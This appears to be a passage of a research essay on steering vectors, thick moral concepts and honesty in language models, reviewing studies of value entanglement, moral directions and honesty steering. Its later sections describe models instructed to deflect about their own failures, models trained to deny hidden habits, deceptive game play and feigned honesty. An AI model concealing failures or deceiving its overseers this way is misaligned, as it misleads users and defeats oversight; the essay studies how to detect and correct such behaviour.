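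Whether the evaluation belongs to a word's meaning or only to its use makes little difference here. Models learn from how people use words, so they would pick up the evaluation either way.

### Why a decomposition proves so little

We can write any vector as any other vector plus a remainder. *Courageous* equals *bread* plus the difference between them, but that doesn't make courage partly bread. So if a researcher splits a cruelty vector into a "badness" part and a "descriptive" part, the split alone doesn't show that the concept has those parts. The parts must also be useful for other concepts. For example, what remains of *reckless* after removing badness should also work as the descriptive part of *courageous*.

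Finding the two parts at right angles would be weak evidence that they are independent, because in a space of 1,600 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about a degree and a half of a right angle. Lee and colleagues report that this weakened earlier claims that models keep independent concepts at right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online post, argues that the tidy geometry reported for concepts appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

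Parallel differences are better evidence, but they support a regular relation between concepts rather than composition. Country and capital was one of the 26 concepts with roughly parallel differences in Llama 2, so the step from France to Paris is roughly parallel to the step from Italy to Rome, even though France is not a component of Paris.

A researcher might instead train a probe on descriptions of acts and find a direction that picks out the courageous ones, including new cases. This would not refute the shapelessness thesis, because the similarity the probe finds may be at least partly evaluative. A model's activations may already encode that the child was worth saving and the hat was not, and the probe can use that information. Väyrynen's formulation of the thesis also concerns which acts really are courageous, across all actual and possible cases, whereas the probe is trained to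 predict which acts the people who labelled the examples called courageous.

Successful learning isn't evidence against shapelessness. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) cites Dancy's argument that neural networks show how someone could master a concept whose instances share no descriptive pattern. Blackburn had already suggested in 1981 that concepts with such a pattern are easier to teach, so we should expect most of ours to have one.

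### Why a failure proves little too

If a probe for a non-evaluative pattern fails, the researcher may have looked for the wrong pattern. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, which might have suggested that the model didn't represent the board linearly. But probes for "my piece" and "your piece" were right 99% of the time. A researcher who probes for "faces danger" and fails to find courage could be making the same kind of mistake.

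Similarly, if no single vector steers a model towards courage, that doesn't show that the concept's descriptive and evaluative parts are inseparable. A constant vector also fails for *Tuesday*, which has no evaluative part. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was less reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in different directions. Braun attributes this to a straight line being a poor approximation of how the model represents some behaviours. This could easily apply to courage, since scenes of a fire, a corrupt boss and a dangerous medical trial may produce very different activations. Rarity in the training data could be another reason. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that models represent a relation linearly when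 the related words often occur together in training, as with countries and capitals, but not when they seldom do, as with companies and their chief executives.

Engels and colleagues test whether a feature with several dimensions is separable, but they mean statistical independence, which isn't what the philosophers are arguing about. They call a feature separable if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, and they also count it as reducible if it splits into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of a separable pair, while the circle of days is irreducible. Suppose that in 100 uses of our four words, "courageous" and "stingy" appear 40 times each and "reckless" and "frugal" 10 times each. Learning that a word is about danger then raises the chance that it is praise from 50% to 80%, so the description and evaluation aren't independent,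 even if every activation is exactly the sum in the table. The test would be measuring how often people praise those who face danger rather than whether *courageous* has parts.

### Is a language model McDowell's outsider?

Language models usually apply words like "courageous" much as people do, though they presumably feel no admiration. One might think this settles the matter in Hare's favour, because McDowell said an outsider who didn't share the admiration couldn't apply such words this way.

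A language model differs from McDowell's outsider, who doesn't try to make sense of what the community admires, because its training text is full of that admiration. The text contains eulogies, gossip, excuses, sermons and arguments about whether some rescue was worth it, and a model has to be sensitive to what people value to predict such text well. That makes it more like the anthropologist who learns to use "chaste" without approving of chastity. This comparison doesn't require that the model grasp anything, only that its predictions can draw on the community's evaluations, as the outsider's cannot.

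Hare imagined a hard-bitten person who recognises the qualities that others call kind, doesn't value them, and can still predict which new cases people will call kind. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes these qualities are descriptive, which is the point in dispute. We also don't know that a language model relies only on descriptive qualities, so it is a poor stand-in for this person. Blomberg also thinks McDowell's side hasn't explained how grasping the point of an evaluation differs from accepting it. Language models make that objection more pressing, because a model can predict the verdicts of communities that disagree and can hardly accept them all.

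To make a model a real outsider, researchers could remove praise and blame from its training text, then show it rescues marked only "X" or "not X" and ask it about the manuscript. If it answered correctly, that would be evidence that a non-evaluative pattern exists, at least in how that community uses the word. However, deleting words like "good" and "admirable" wouldn't be enough, because descriptions of a statue in the square or a cheering crowd also show what people admire. If researchers removed all such clues too, the model might fail just because it knew too little about people.

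### The same push for the child and the hat

The embedded evaluation creates a problem for steering regardless of who is right about separability. How the goods at stake compare with the harm differs between the child, the manuscript and the hat, but a steering vector is the same in all three cases.

Bigelow and colleagues give a simple account of what such a constant push does. They treat a model's behaviour as reflecting a degree of belief in a concept, measured in log odds:

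log odds = prior + evidence from the text

In this account, steering changes the prior by the same amount whatever the text, and the text supplies the evidence. The account's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as psychopathy, at steering strengths not used in the fitting.

Nobody has shown that it also holds for judgements of courage, but suppose it does. Suppose also that a model's log odds of calling a rescue courageous are 3 for the child, 0 for the manuscript and −4 for the hat, which correspond to probabilities of about 95%, 50% and 2%. A vector that adds 2 to the log odds raises the probabilities to 99%, 88% and 12%, with the largest change in the disputed case, the manuscript. A vector that adds 6 raises the hat to 88%. The order stays the same at every strength, so if a model wrongly ranked the hat above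 the manuscript, this kind of steering could not correct it. The model would apply the word "courageous" more readily but would be no better at telling courage from foolishness. Its conduct could go wrong in the same way if it became more willing to take risks whether or not they were worth taking.

Non-evaluative concepts can raise the same difficulty. *Tall for her age* also depends on a comparison, and a constant push towards it would eventually make the model apply it to short children.

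Steering with a courage vector may still be sensitive to the situation, because the layers after the vector could weigh the details of each case, as they do with a written instruction. The instruction "be courageous" is also the same in every situation, but a capable model can respond to it differently when a child is in the house than when only a hat is. To test whether the vector works this way or adds a fixed bonus in every case, one could add it to all three rescues and compare the changes in log odds. Roughly equal changes would suggest a fixed bonus. If the vector raised the log odds for the child and perhaps the manuscript but not for the hat, it would be drawing on the model's judgement of what is worth a risk.

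## Do language models keep moral evaluation apart from other content?

If a language model handles *courageous* as a description plus praise, it needs a representation of praise that applies to many different acts. Researchers have found directions that behave roughly like this. They have also found that in many models, moral evaluation affects judgements it shouldn't, such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

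### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

Cho and colleagues tested whether models confuse moral, grammatical and economic value. They took 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, and wrote each in four versions with more and more mistakes, down to "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes", which gave 68 sentences. For a second set of 68, they kept the grammar correct and added a background object at one of four price levels. In the kidney sentence, for example, the nurse wears either a $25 Casio or a Patek Philippe worth tens of thousands of dollars. In both sets, how good the act is doesn't predict the grammar or the price.

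One group of English speakers rated the first set of sentences for morality and another rated it for grammar, both from −10 to +10, with 41 ratings per sentence on each scale. The morality and grammar ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. For the second set, the standard was the objects' shop prices.

Many models did not keep moral value apart from the other qualities they were rating. Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 and the grammar of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water at 9.29. People rated the grammatically flawless versions of both sentences at 8.22. The table shows how closely some models' ratings followed morality and how closely they followed the quality the models were asked to rate.

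| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and the model's own moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
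| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings followed its moral ratings much more closely than they followed real prices. Cho and colleagues call this value entanglement. They report that closed models did not entangle morality with grammar, but GPT-3.5 did, so the claim holds only for the recent closed models they tested. Two small closed models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did entangle morality with price.

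The two kinds of entanglement don't always occur together. In Gemma 3 27B, morality was entangled with grammar but hardly with price, while Qwen3 32B showed the reverse. That would be surprising if both kinds came from a single, general representation of "good" in each model.

Some of the price effect may come from how the question is worded. The prompt asks the model to "rate the sentence in terms of the value of the purchasable good", and a small model could easily rate the whole scene instead of the watch. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation between morality and grammar was no longer significant in any of the 11 open models that had shown it. The correlation between morality and price remained significant in 4 of 19 models, including Qwen2.5 7B. So most of these models can rate the values separately but don't reliably do so when they answer immediately.

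The confusion also went only one way. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with human moral ratings and 0.06 with human grammar ratings. If the model judged everything by one general sense of "good", bad grammar should have slightly lowered its moral rating of the kidney donation. Cho and colleagues suggest that training may emphasise moral judgement more than the other two. The choice of sentences may also contribute, since a wristwatch is easy to overlook next to a kidney donation, though the errors in the worst sentences are hard to miss.

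### Is it morality or just pleasantness?

Good acts are usually pleasant to read about and bad acts unpleasant, so the models might be responding to pleasantness rather than moral value. The difference matters for thick concepts because a word like *sunny* can be pleasant without evaluating anything.

To check this, the researchers wrote 17 morally neutral scenes, from sinking into a hot bath on a cold day to finding a rotting rat behind a cupboard. They then varied the grammar and the background objects as before. Across the 11 models in which morality was entangled with grammar, the average correlation with grammar ratings was 0.37 for morality but below 0.2 for pleasantness. Pleasantness had a significant effect only in Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of these models, but its correlation was positive in all 11, so it may have had a weak influence.

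The results for price were less clear. Pleasantness correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality. That model apparently rates objects as more valuable beside something pleasant, such as a hot bath, as well as beside a good deed, so the 0.73 is poor evidence of a specifically moral influence.

A second control separated morality from pleasantness more directly by giving good acts unpleasant circumstances and bad acts pleasant ones. In one scene, a market trader has sold almost nothing all morning but runs after an old man who has overpaid. In its partner, the trader has sold out by noon and keeps the extra money. Such scenes reduced the correlation between morality and pleasantness from 1.00 to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. After a statistical adjustment for the remaining overlap,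 Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings still correlated at 0.30 with its grammar ratings and 0.46 with its price ratings. Claude Opus 4.8, not people, supplied the pleasantness ratings for this adjustment, although its morality and grammar ratings of the original sentences closely matched human ones.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the entanglement reflects moral value rather than pleasantness. This seems right for grammar, but both appear to matter for price, at least in Qwen2.5 7B. Cho and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that bad acts and bad grammar go together simply because both make sentences improbable. The correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings was 0.49 after adjusting for the probability it assigned to each sentence.

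### What the moral direction contains

Ratings can show that a model confuses two kinds of value, but not what happens inside it, so the researchers built a direction for each kind of value by difference of means and measured where each sentence fell along it. In Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at up to 0.75. Positions along the moral and economic directions correlated positively in early layers but strongly negatively (−0.80) at layer 17. A single direction for general goodness seems unlikely to produce that reversal.

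The base versions of these models, trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, also showed overlap. Cho and colleagues suspect that ordinary language is one cause, since people call deeds, meals and sentences "good".

The good acts used to build the moral direction include smuggling water into a war zone under threat of being shot, running into a burning building for six strangers and standing between a civilian and a gunman. The bad acts include engineering a virus to target an ethnic group and releasing a swarm of nanobots on a city. So the two sets may differ in courage, physical danger and advanced technology as well as moral value. This is hard to avoid, because even a direction for a thin concept has to come from particular acts, which always have other features too, and the most obvious good acts tend to be courageous or kind.

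The direction seems to capture something more general. Positions along it correlated significantly with human ratings of 464 other moral scenarios, but not with ratings of how large animals are, how warm US states are or how wet different kinds of weather are.

Plain ablation of the direction had not worked reliably, so the researchers then used double ablation, which reverses the moral component. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68.

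Cho and colleagues don't know why plain ablation failed, but suggest that the model may represent morality strongly or redundantly. To see how redundancy could have this effect, suppose the model's answer depends on two equal copies of an act's moral value, which each add 2 points for a good act and subtract 2 for a bad one. Removing one copy shrinks the gap between good and bad acts from 8 points to 4, but doesn't change the order of the acts or the correlation with human ratings. Reversing one copy makes the two cancel, so the gap disappears.

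Reversing the moral component while Qwen2.5 7B was rating prices raised the correlation between its ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. The grammar ratings improved too, and Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B gave similar results. Ratings of animal size did not change, so the intervention wasn't simply disrupting the model. This is much better evidence than overlapping directions, because it shows that moral information was interfering with the other judgements.

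The improvement after reversing the direction also fits the redundancy explanation. If moral value had affected the model's price estimates through this direction alone, reversing it should have made the model overvalue objects beside bad acts, which would be just as inaccurate. The improvement makes more sense if the reversed component cancelled out moral information that reached the answer by another route, but nobody has tested this directly.

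These measurements require access to a model's activations, so the researchers could not repeat them on closed models. They instead tested OpenAI's and Google's embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, and found that these also mixed morality with grammar. They suggest that closed models may have the same entanglement internally and correct it before answering. The evidence for this is weak, because the direction used to represent grammar in OpenAI's embedding model barely tracked it, with a correlation of only 0.14 with human grammar ratings.

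### Do different moral theories share one sense of approval?

If *courageous*, *kind* and *just* all contain the same evaluation, different kinds of moral judgement should share it too. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) looked for this shared evaluation using questions from the ETHICS benchmark, which has separate sets for five approaches to morality. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism by their consequences, and virtue ethics by the character they show. The other two sets cover justice and commonsense morality.

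Xu and colleagues trained a linear probe on questions from each of five approaches to ethics and tested it on the other four, in six open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. If a model represented all of ethics on one scale from bad to good, each probe should do about equally well on the other four approaches. In Llama 3.3 70B, the deontology probe was right on 67% of virtue questions, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51% of justice questions, about the same as guessing. The probes also gave high confidence to wrong answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that models have distinct but overlapping representations of the five approaches.

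Their own follow-up tests weaken this conclusion. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions often changed, so the probes had partly learned the benchmark's wording. Steering with the probes' directions pushed the model toward option A or toward option B, but didn't make it better at choosing the ethically correct one.

Xu and colleagues still regard the uneven transfer as a sound finding, arguing that probes relying on generic surface cues would have transferred evenly. But each set of questions has its own template, and a probe that had learned one template would fail on another even if the model used a single scale of good and bad. The sets also test different judgments. In the ETHICS virtue questions, the task is to decide whether a trait word fits what someone did. The right answer can be "yes" for *rude* as well as for *polite*, so a probe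 for the right answer is not a probe for goodness.

The researchers also found that models were less consistent in their choices when the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed. The correlation was 0.36 in Mistral 7B and about 0.3 in two other models. This could mean that two kinds of evaluation were competing inside the model, but the researchers did not rule out that hard questions caused both the disagreement and the inconsistency.

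*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* gives more direct evidence of a shared component. Across 13 open models and six moral systems, it finds that each system has its own direction, but that all the directions lie in a "shared endorsement subspace", a small set of dimensions within the model's activations. Researchers can substitute one direction for another when they intervene on the model, though some substitutions work better than others.

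Different directions can have the same effect. Suppose the later layers compute approval of an act by adding the first two numbers in the activation. Raising the first number by 3 then has the same effect on approval as raising the second by 3, even though the two directions are at right angles. Removing only the first number's contribution would leave the second intact, which is another possible reason why plain ablation of the moral direction failed in Qwen2.5 7B. The paper makes a similar point about safety, that a defence which guards one moral direction can miss attacks along others in the same subspace.

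The subspace already exists in models trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changes the subspace more than later training on people's preferences does.

This is the closest anyone has come to finding a general evaluative component, but the directions may share something other than approval. According to *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), the largest part of such vectors amounts to a generic request to apply some ethical framework. A similar doubt applies to the finding in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) that directions for six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, overlapped much more than directions for non-moral concepts. The probes in that study learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, not good acts from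 bad ones, so the overlap could represent moral subject matter or emotional intensity.

### Why cruelty is harder to test than grammar

These studies compare moral value with other kinds of value, or one moral theory with another, but none isolates the evaluation within a single thick concept.

The sentence sets that revealed entanglement would not work for cruelty. Cho and colleagues could treat any correlation between morality and grammar as a mistake because people's ratings of the two are almost unrelated. But people would correctly rate most cruel acts as bad, so an overlap between a model's directions for cruelty and badness would not be a mistake. The overlap also would not show that *cruel* contains *bad* as a part, since separabilists and inseparabilists both expect cruel acts to be bad.

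A researcher could learn more by reversing the moral component and then asking the model which acts are cruel. If Hare was right that the description alone settles what a thick word applies to, the model should class the same acts as cruel as before, even if it no longer rates them as bad. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, cruelty involves wanting some evil or being indifferent to it. If they are right, the model's answers should change most in cases that depend on what counts as an evil, such as Putnam's example of deliberately leading a young person away from a great talent, and least in cases of plain torture.

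The moral direction may partly encode cruelty, because some of the bad acts used to build it were cruel. The researcher would first have to rebuild it from bad acts that aren't cruel, such as fraud against a large bank, and good acts that have nothing to do with kindness. If the model could then no longer identify cruel acts at all, inseparabilists might take that as support for their view.

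## What has steering for honesty achieved?

Researchers have been steering models for honesty longer than for any other ethical concept, but they have used the word to mean at least three things. An example from *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) helps show the differences. A seller knows that a cycling helmet causes severe allergic reactions in more than 5% of users, and a customer with sensitive skin asks whether it is safe. If the seller replies that it has never caused a reaction, the reply is false and insincere. If the seller had never heard of the reactions, the same reply would be false but sincere. If the seller says that some customers with sensitive skin have worn the helmet without problems, the reply may be true and sincere, but it is still dishonest because the seller wants the customer to draw a false conclusion.

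Honesty as a character trait therefore takes more than true and sincere statements. An honest person also avoids misleading people and can tell when they owe someone the truth. The seller owes this customer the allergy figures, but doesn't owe anyone the details of a colleague's divorce.

Only the trait of honesty is clearly thick. We can say whether a statement is true, or whether it matches what the speaker believes, without evaluating anything, but saying what a seller owes a customer requires an evaluation. This may be why *honest* seems to fall between thick and descriptive concepts. Getting a model to say what it believes would therefore be a success with a mostly descriptive concept, and weak evidence that steering can handle a thick concept like cruelty.

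### From true answers to sincere ones

Two methods from 2023 began this work. In inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to tell true answers from false ones, then steered only the parts of the model where the probes worked best. They evaluated the method by whether the model's answers were true. In representation engineering, Zou and colleagues contrasted a model told to be honest with the same model told to be dishonest. This contrast is closer to sincerity, but one of their main tests also measured whether the answers were true.

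*The Road To Honest AI*, an essay that discusses this work, asks whether a vector for power-seeking changes how a model behaves or only what it mentions. This worry is less serious for honesty, because giving a written answer can itself be lying or telling the truth. Ackerman's *Representation Tuning* (2024) raised or lowered the honesty of Llama 2 13B Chat by adding or subtracting honesty vectors, then trained the vectors into the model so that it didn't need steering during generation. The tests mostly used factual questions with two possible answers.

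Scoring answers for truth can't distinguish a model that lies from one that doesn't know the answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. MASK first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then puts it in a situation that encourages a false answer and compares the two replies. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and still says so under pressure, counts as honest. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest.

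Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used MASK to test seven open models. They built a vector at each layer from pairs of prompts that elicit honest and dishonest behaviour, so both the contrast and the score concerned sincerity. They then steered at many layers at once, with a strength at layer ℓ of

α = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is the layer with the strongest push and σ sets how widely the push spreads. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, for example, the strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and 0.14 at layers 8 and 24.

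Spreading the steering across layers raised Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 20.8 to 38.0 out of 100. It also raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 27.0 to 33.9, while steering at a single layer lowered it to 24.4. Single-layer steering worked better only in Mistral 7B, where it raised the score from 18.9 to 40.7, compared with 32.9 for steering across layers. These scores may be slightly too high, because Góral and colleagues tuned their settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported the average for the whole benchmark. Their main results also don't cover coherence or general ability, so it is unclear whether the steering made the models worse in those respects.

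Huan and colleagues tested whether steering for honesty weakens a model's other abilities. They derived a vector by contrasting 200 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a factual description of the capital of France and the second tells the model to say that it is Berlin. Adding the vector to Llama 3.1 8B raised its rate of honest answers from 20% to 60% on prompts that told it to lie, and subtracting it reduced the rate to zero. Adding it also slightly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 61.3% to 59.7%. But the lies in the test were crude, and a model steered away from them may still deceive in subtler ways, such as by misleading a customer about a helmet.

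Removing unrelated differences between the honest and dishonest examples might produce a better vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep only the sparse autoencoder features whose average activity differs most between the two sets, and build the vector from the filtered activations. They did not test honesty, but for sycophancy, one of their six concepts, filtering raised the success rate of difference of means from 16% to 26% in Llama 3.1 8B. That is five more successes on 50 test prompts, and it is the best of four settings. Filtering would not correct badly matched honesty examples. If the honest ones are also more apologetic, the filtered vector will probably still make the model apologise.

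### Owning up to a failure

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, came closer to honesty as a trait. They gave a model a role and told it that it had failed in that role, for example by missing a security hole in a code review. A user then asked what had happened. The model answered each of 50 scenarios twice, once when instructed to report truthfully and once when instructed to deflect. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, which helps keep the subject matter out of the steering vector.

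Another model scored replies to 112 new scenarios from 0 to 100, using a statement of what the reply should disclose. Non-committal avoidance received at most 59, partial disclosure 60 to 75, and full disclosure at least 90. Concealment therefore counted as dishonest in both the contrast and the score, even when the model said nothing false. Huan and colleagues note that MASK covers only false statements.

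Herbster and colleagues compared adding the usual fixed vector with two methods that steer only when an activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. Suppose the boundary along the honesty direction is at 2 and a typical honest activation is at 6. Their target method moves any activation below 2 straight to 6. Their mirror method reflects it across the boundary, so an activation at −1 moves to 5, but one at 1.9 moves only to 2.1.

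The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. AlpacaEval compares the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's, so a win rate of 50% means no loss of quality.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to report truthfully, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82.2% | 50% |
| Told to deflect, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | – |
| Told to deflect, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69% | about 9% |
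| Told to deflect, target method | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | about 9% |
| Told to deflect, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | about 42% |

The researchers ran MMLU and AlpacaEval on ordinary questions, without the instruction to deflect. The win rates come from their companion post, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*.

The two methods that restored the most honesty badly damaged the model's answers to ordinary questions. The coherence scores barely reflected this damage, falling by only a few points, because a reply can be fluent and still be much less useful. The target method did so much damage because many activations from ordinary questions fell near or below the honesty boundary in Llama, and the method moved all those below it a long way. The mirror method barely moved the activations near the boundary, but it restored less honesty.

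The trade-off was different in Qwen3.6 27B, where the fixed vector raised honesty from 31 to 80, with coherence at 93. The target method reached 66 on honesty and the mirror method 54. The target method lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. The damage therefore depends on the model as well as the method, and settings that work for one model may harm another.

The same study steered models for compassion while instructing them to be dismissive. The contrast was between compassionate and dismissive replies to 50 emotionally difficult messages, and the score measured how much compassion a reply expressed. Steering raised the score to between 71 and 78 in both models, from 25 in Llama and 20 in Qwen. Prompting for compassion produced scores of 81 and 83, respectively. The mirror method barely lowered Llama's MMLU score, which was 82.1%.

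Compassion was easier to restore than honesty, perhaps because the compassionate and dismissive replies differed more clearly in the model's activations. But compassion was also scored more leniently, because its judge had only the message and the reply, while the honesty judge had a list of facts the reply should disclose. A model could score well on compassion by sounding warm, even if it said nothing helpful. Compassion arguably also involves judging what would be good for the other person, which the test did not measure separately.

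Both effects lasted through longer conversations. In 20 five-turn conversations, some based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal and Theranos, a simulated user asked about a different hidden aspect of a failure on each turn. All three methods kept honesty close to that of the model told to be honest. The fixed vector made the model repeat itself most, and over ten turns of emotional support it also made the replies less coherent.

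### More honest, or less obedient?

The vector may work partly by weakening the instruction to deflect. For the results in the table above, Herbster and colleagues steered the model both while it processed the prompt and while it wrote. When they steered only the reply, Llama's honesty rose from 24 to just 38–42. They suggest that steering during the prompt makes the malicious instruction less influential before the model starts writing. Weakening an instruction to deceive is useful, but it achieves less than giving a model a disposition to be honest.

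The vector seems to do more than cancel such orders, because it also worked on AuditBench, where nobody gives one. The benchmark's models have hidden habits that they were trained to deny. An investigating agent discovered the habits 42–44% of the time without steering, and 83–91% of the time when it could steer the models with the honesty vector. An honesty-steering tool from the original benchmark reached only 35–39%. False confessions would not have helped, because the agent had to identify the real habit.

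It is harder to say whether the models in such tests were lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. In seven families of models trained to behave deceptively, they found mostly limited evidence that the models held beliefs contradicting what they said. The AuditBench result may therefore show that steering can uncover information a model has learned not to report, even if the model's denials were not strictly lies.

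Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors must deceive the other players to win. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The researchers say they left out the fixed vector because the other two methods restore honesty without measurably reducing ability, so the wins reflect the impostors' honesty rather than poor play. But their own results show that the target method greatly reduced this model's ability, so the 80% is better evidence of restored honesty than the 95%.

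Everyone in *Among Us* has agreed to play a game of deception, so an impostor who bluffs is no more dishonest, in the ordinary sense, than a poker player who does. A vector for honesty therefore shouldn't change this bluffing. If it makes impostors confess, it is steering towards disclosure even when disclosure isn't owed.

On MASK, the same vector raised Llama's honesty from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave in unrelated areas and lowered its MASK score from 56.3% (the baseline in this separate run) to 46.2%. With the target method, the original vector raised honesty to 79.4%, above its level before the harmful training. But the vector only partly corrected the wider misbehavior, reducing the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2%.

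In an Anthropic study from November 2025, by contrast, steering did little for honesty. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised honesty from 27% to 65%, according to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. Herbster and colleagues report that steering cut the dishonesty rate on MASK by about 60%, compared with 15% in Anthropic's study. They credit better contrast examples and a careful search for the right layer. The two groups did not run a controlled comparison, so it is too early to say that steering has caught up with fine-tuning.

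There is also some evidence against a single honesty trait in language models. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, an online post, describes training models to give either true or false final answers, sometimes against their own reasoning. If dishonesty were a general trait, training on false answers might make the models more evasive about unrelated subjects, such as Chinese censorship. The training did change their behaviour, but in the same way whether the answers were true or false.

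Research on lie detectors provides similar evidence. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies from open models. On cases unlike the training examples, the detectors barely outperformed asking a model to spot the lie. Neither result contradicts the successful transfers, since a direction can influence many kinds of dishonesty without being what makes them all dishonest. But together they are a reason not to assume that every form of lying has the same cause. Herbster and colleagues were about 50% confident that the vector would cover forms of misalignment they had not tested.

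### Could the vector capture feigned honesty?

A model steered with an honesty vector might merely sound honest. It could begin with "I want to be completely transparent" and then hide the security hole. *Control vectors as dispositional traits* (Calcagni, 2024) compares steering a model to making an actor improvise a role, and proposes a check. Researchers would write examples of feigned honesty, build a second vector from them and compare it with the honesty vector. If the two were nearly the same, the model would not be distinguishing honesty from its imitation. Calcagni reports no results for this check.

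An invented example shows what comparing an honesty vector with a feigned-honesty vector could reveal. Suppose that disclosing a failure changes an activation by (3, 0) and that sounding frank changes it by (0, 4). If the honest examples do both and the dishonest ones do neither, difference of means gives an honesty vector of (3, 4). Now suppose the examples of feigned honesty sound frank but conceal the failure, and their contrast examples conceal it without sounding frank. The feigned-honesty vector is then (0, 4), and its cosine similarity with the honesty vector is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8. The honesty vector would consist more of manner than of disclosure. Removing its component along (0, 4) would leave (3, 0), the disclosure component the researcher wanted.

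The result would depend on how the researchers wrote the examples. Calcagni suggests statements that describe feigned honesty, but a description of a con man winning someone's trust includes much more than a frank manner. A vector built from such descriptions might look quite different from the honesty vector simply because it represents con men. Pairs of replies that differ only in tone, or only in what they disclose, would make a better test.

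Feigned honesty of this kind can't easily explain the results from Herbster and colleagues. Their judge checked whether the reply disclosed the failure, so a reply that sounded frank but hid the failure should have scored low. But all their self-report scenarios involved a real failure, so the scores can't rule out that the vector makes a model too ready to confess. One could test this by giving the model a role in which it had done nothing wrong, asking the same accusing questions, and checking whether it denies the charge, as an honest model would.

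A person can also tell the truth for dishonest reasons, such as to earn trust before a larger deception. This matters for honesty as a virtue, since most people would not call a swindler honest in the weeks before the swindle. For a model, the practical question is whether it keeps telling the truth when circumstances change. The transfer to other settings is encouraging, but models had no chance in these scenarios to build trust and exploit it later.

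### Tact, bluntness and misleading truths

Huan and colleagues come closest to testing the parts of honesty beyond making true and sincere statements. They built one vector by contrasting white lies with malicious lies, and another by contrasting lies of commission, which state something false, with lies of omission, which leave out something important. They then prompted the model for each kind of lie and measured how often it complied.

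| Kind of lie requested | No steering | Steering towards it | Steering away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 44% | 9% |
| Malicious | 56% | 71% | 5% |
| Commission | 75% | 95% | 6% |
| Omission | 96% | 98% | 13% |

Steering away from each kind of lie worked better than steering towards it. The figures don't show whether the model instead told the truth, told another kind of lie or produced nonsense.

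In one example, the prompt told the model to lie maliciously to a user whose cake was slightly burnt and tasted bad. With the vector for white lies, the model called the cake divine. With the honesty vector added, it called the cake "a bit golden brown" but still said it surely tasted amazing. With the vectors for malice and honesty together, the model called the cake disgusting and blamed the user's incompetence. With the vector for omission, it replied, "It's quite an interesting flavor profile, isn't it?"

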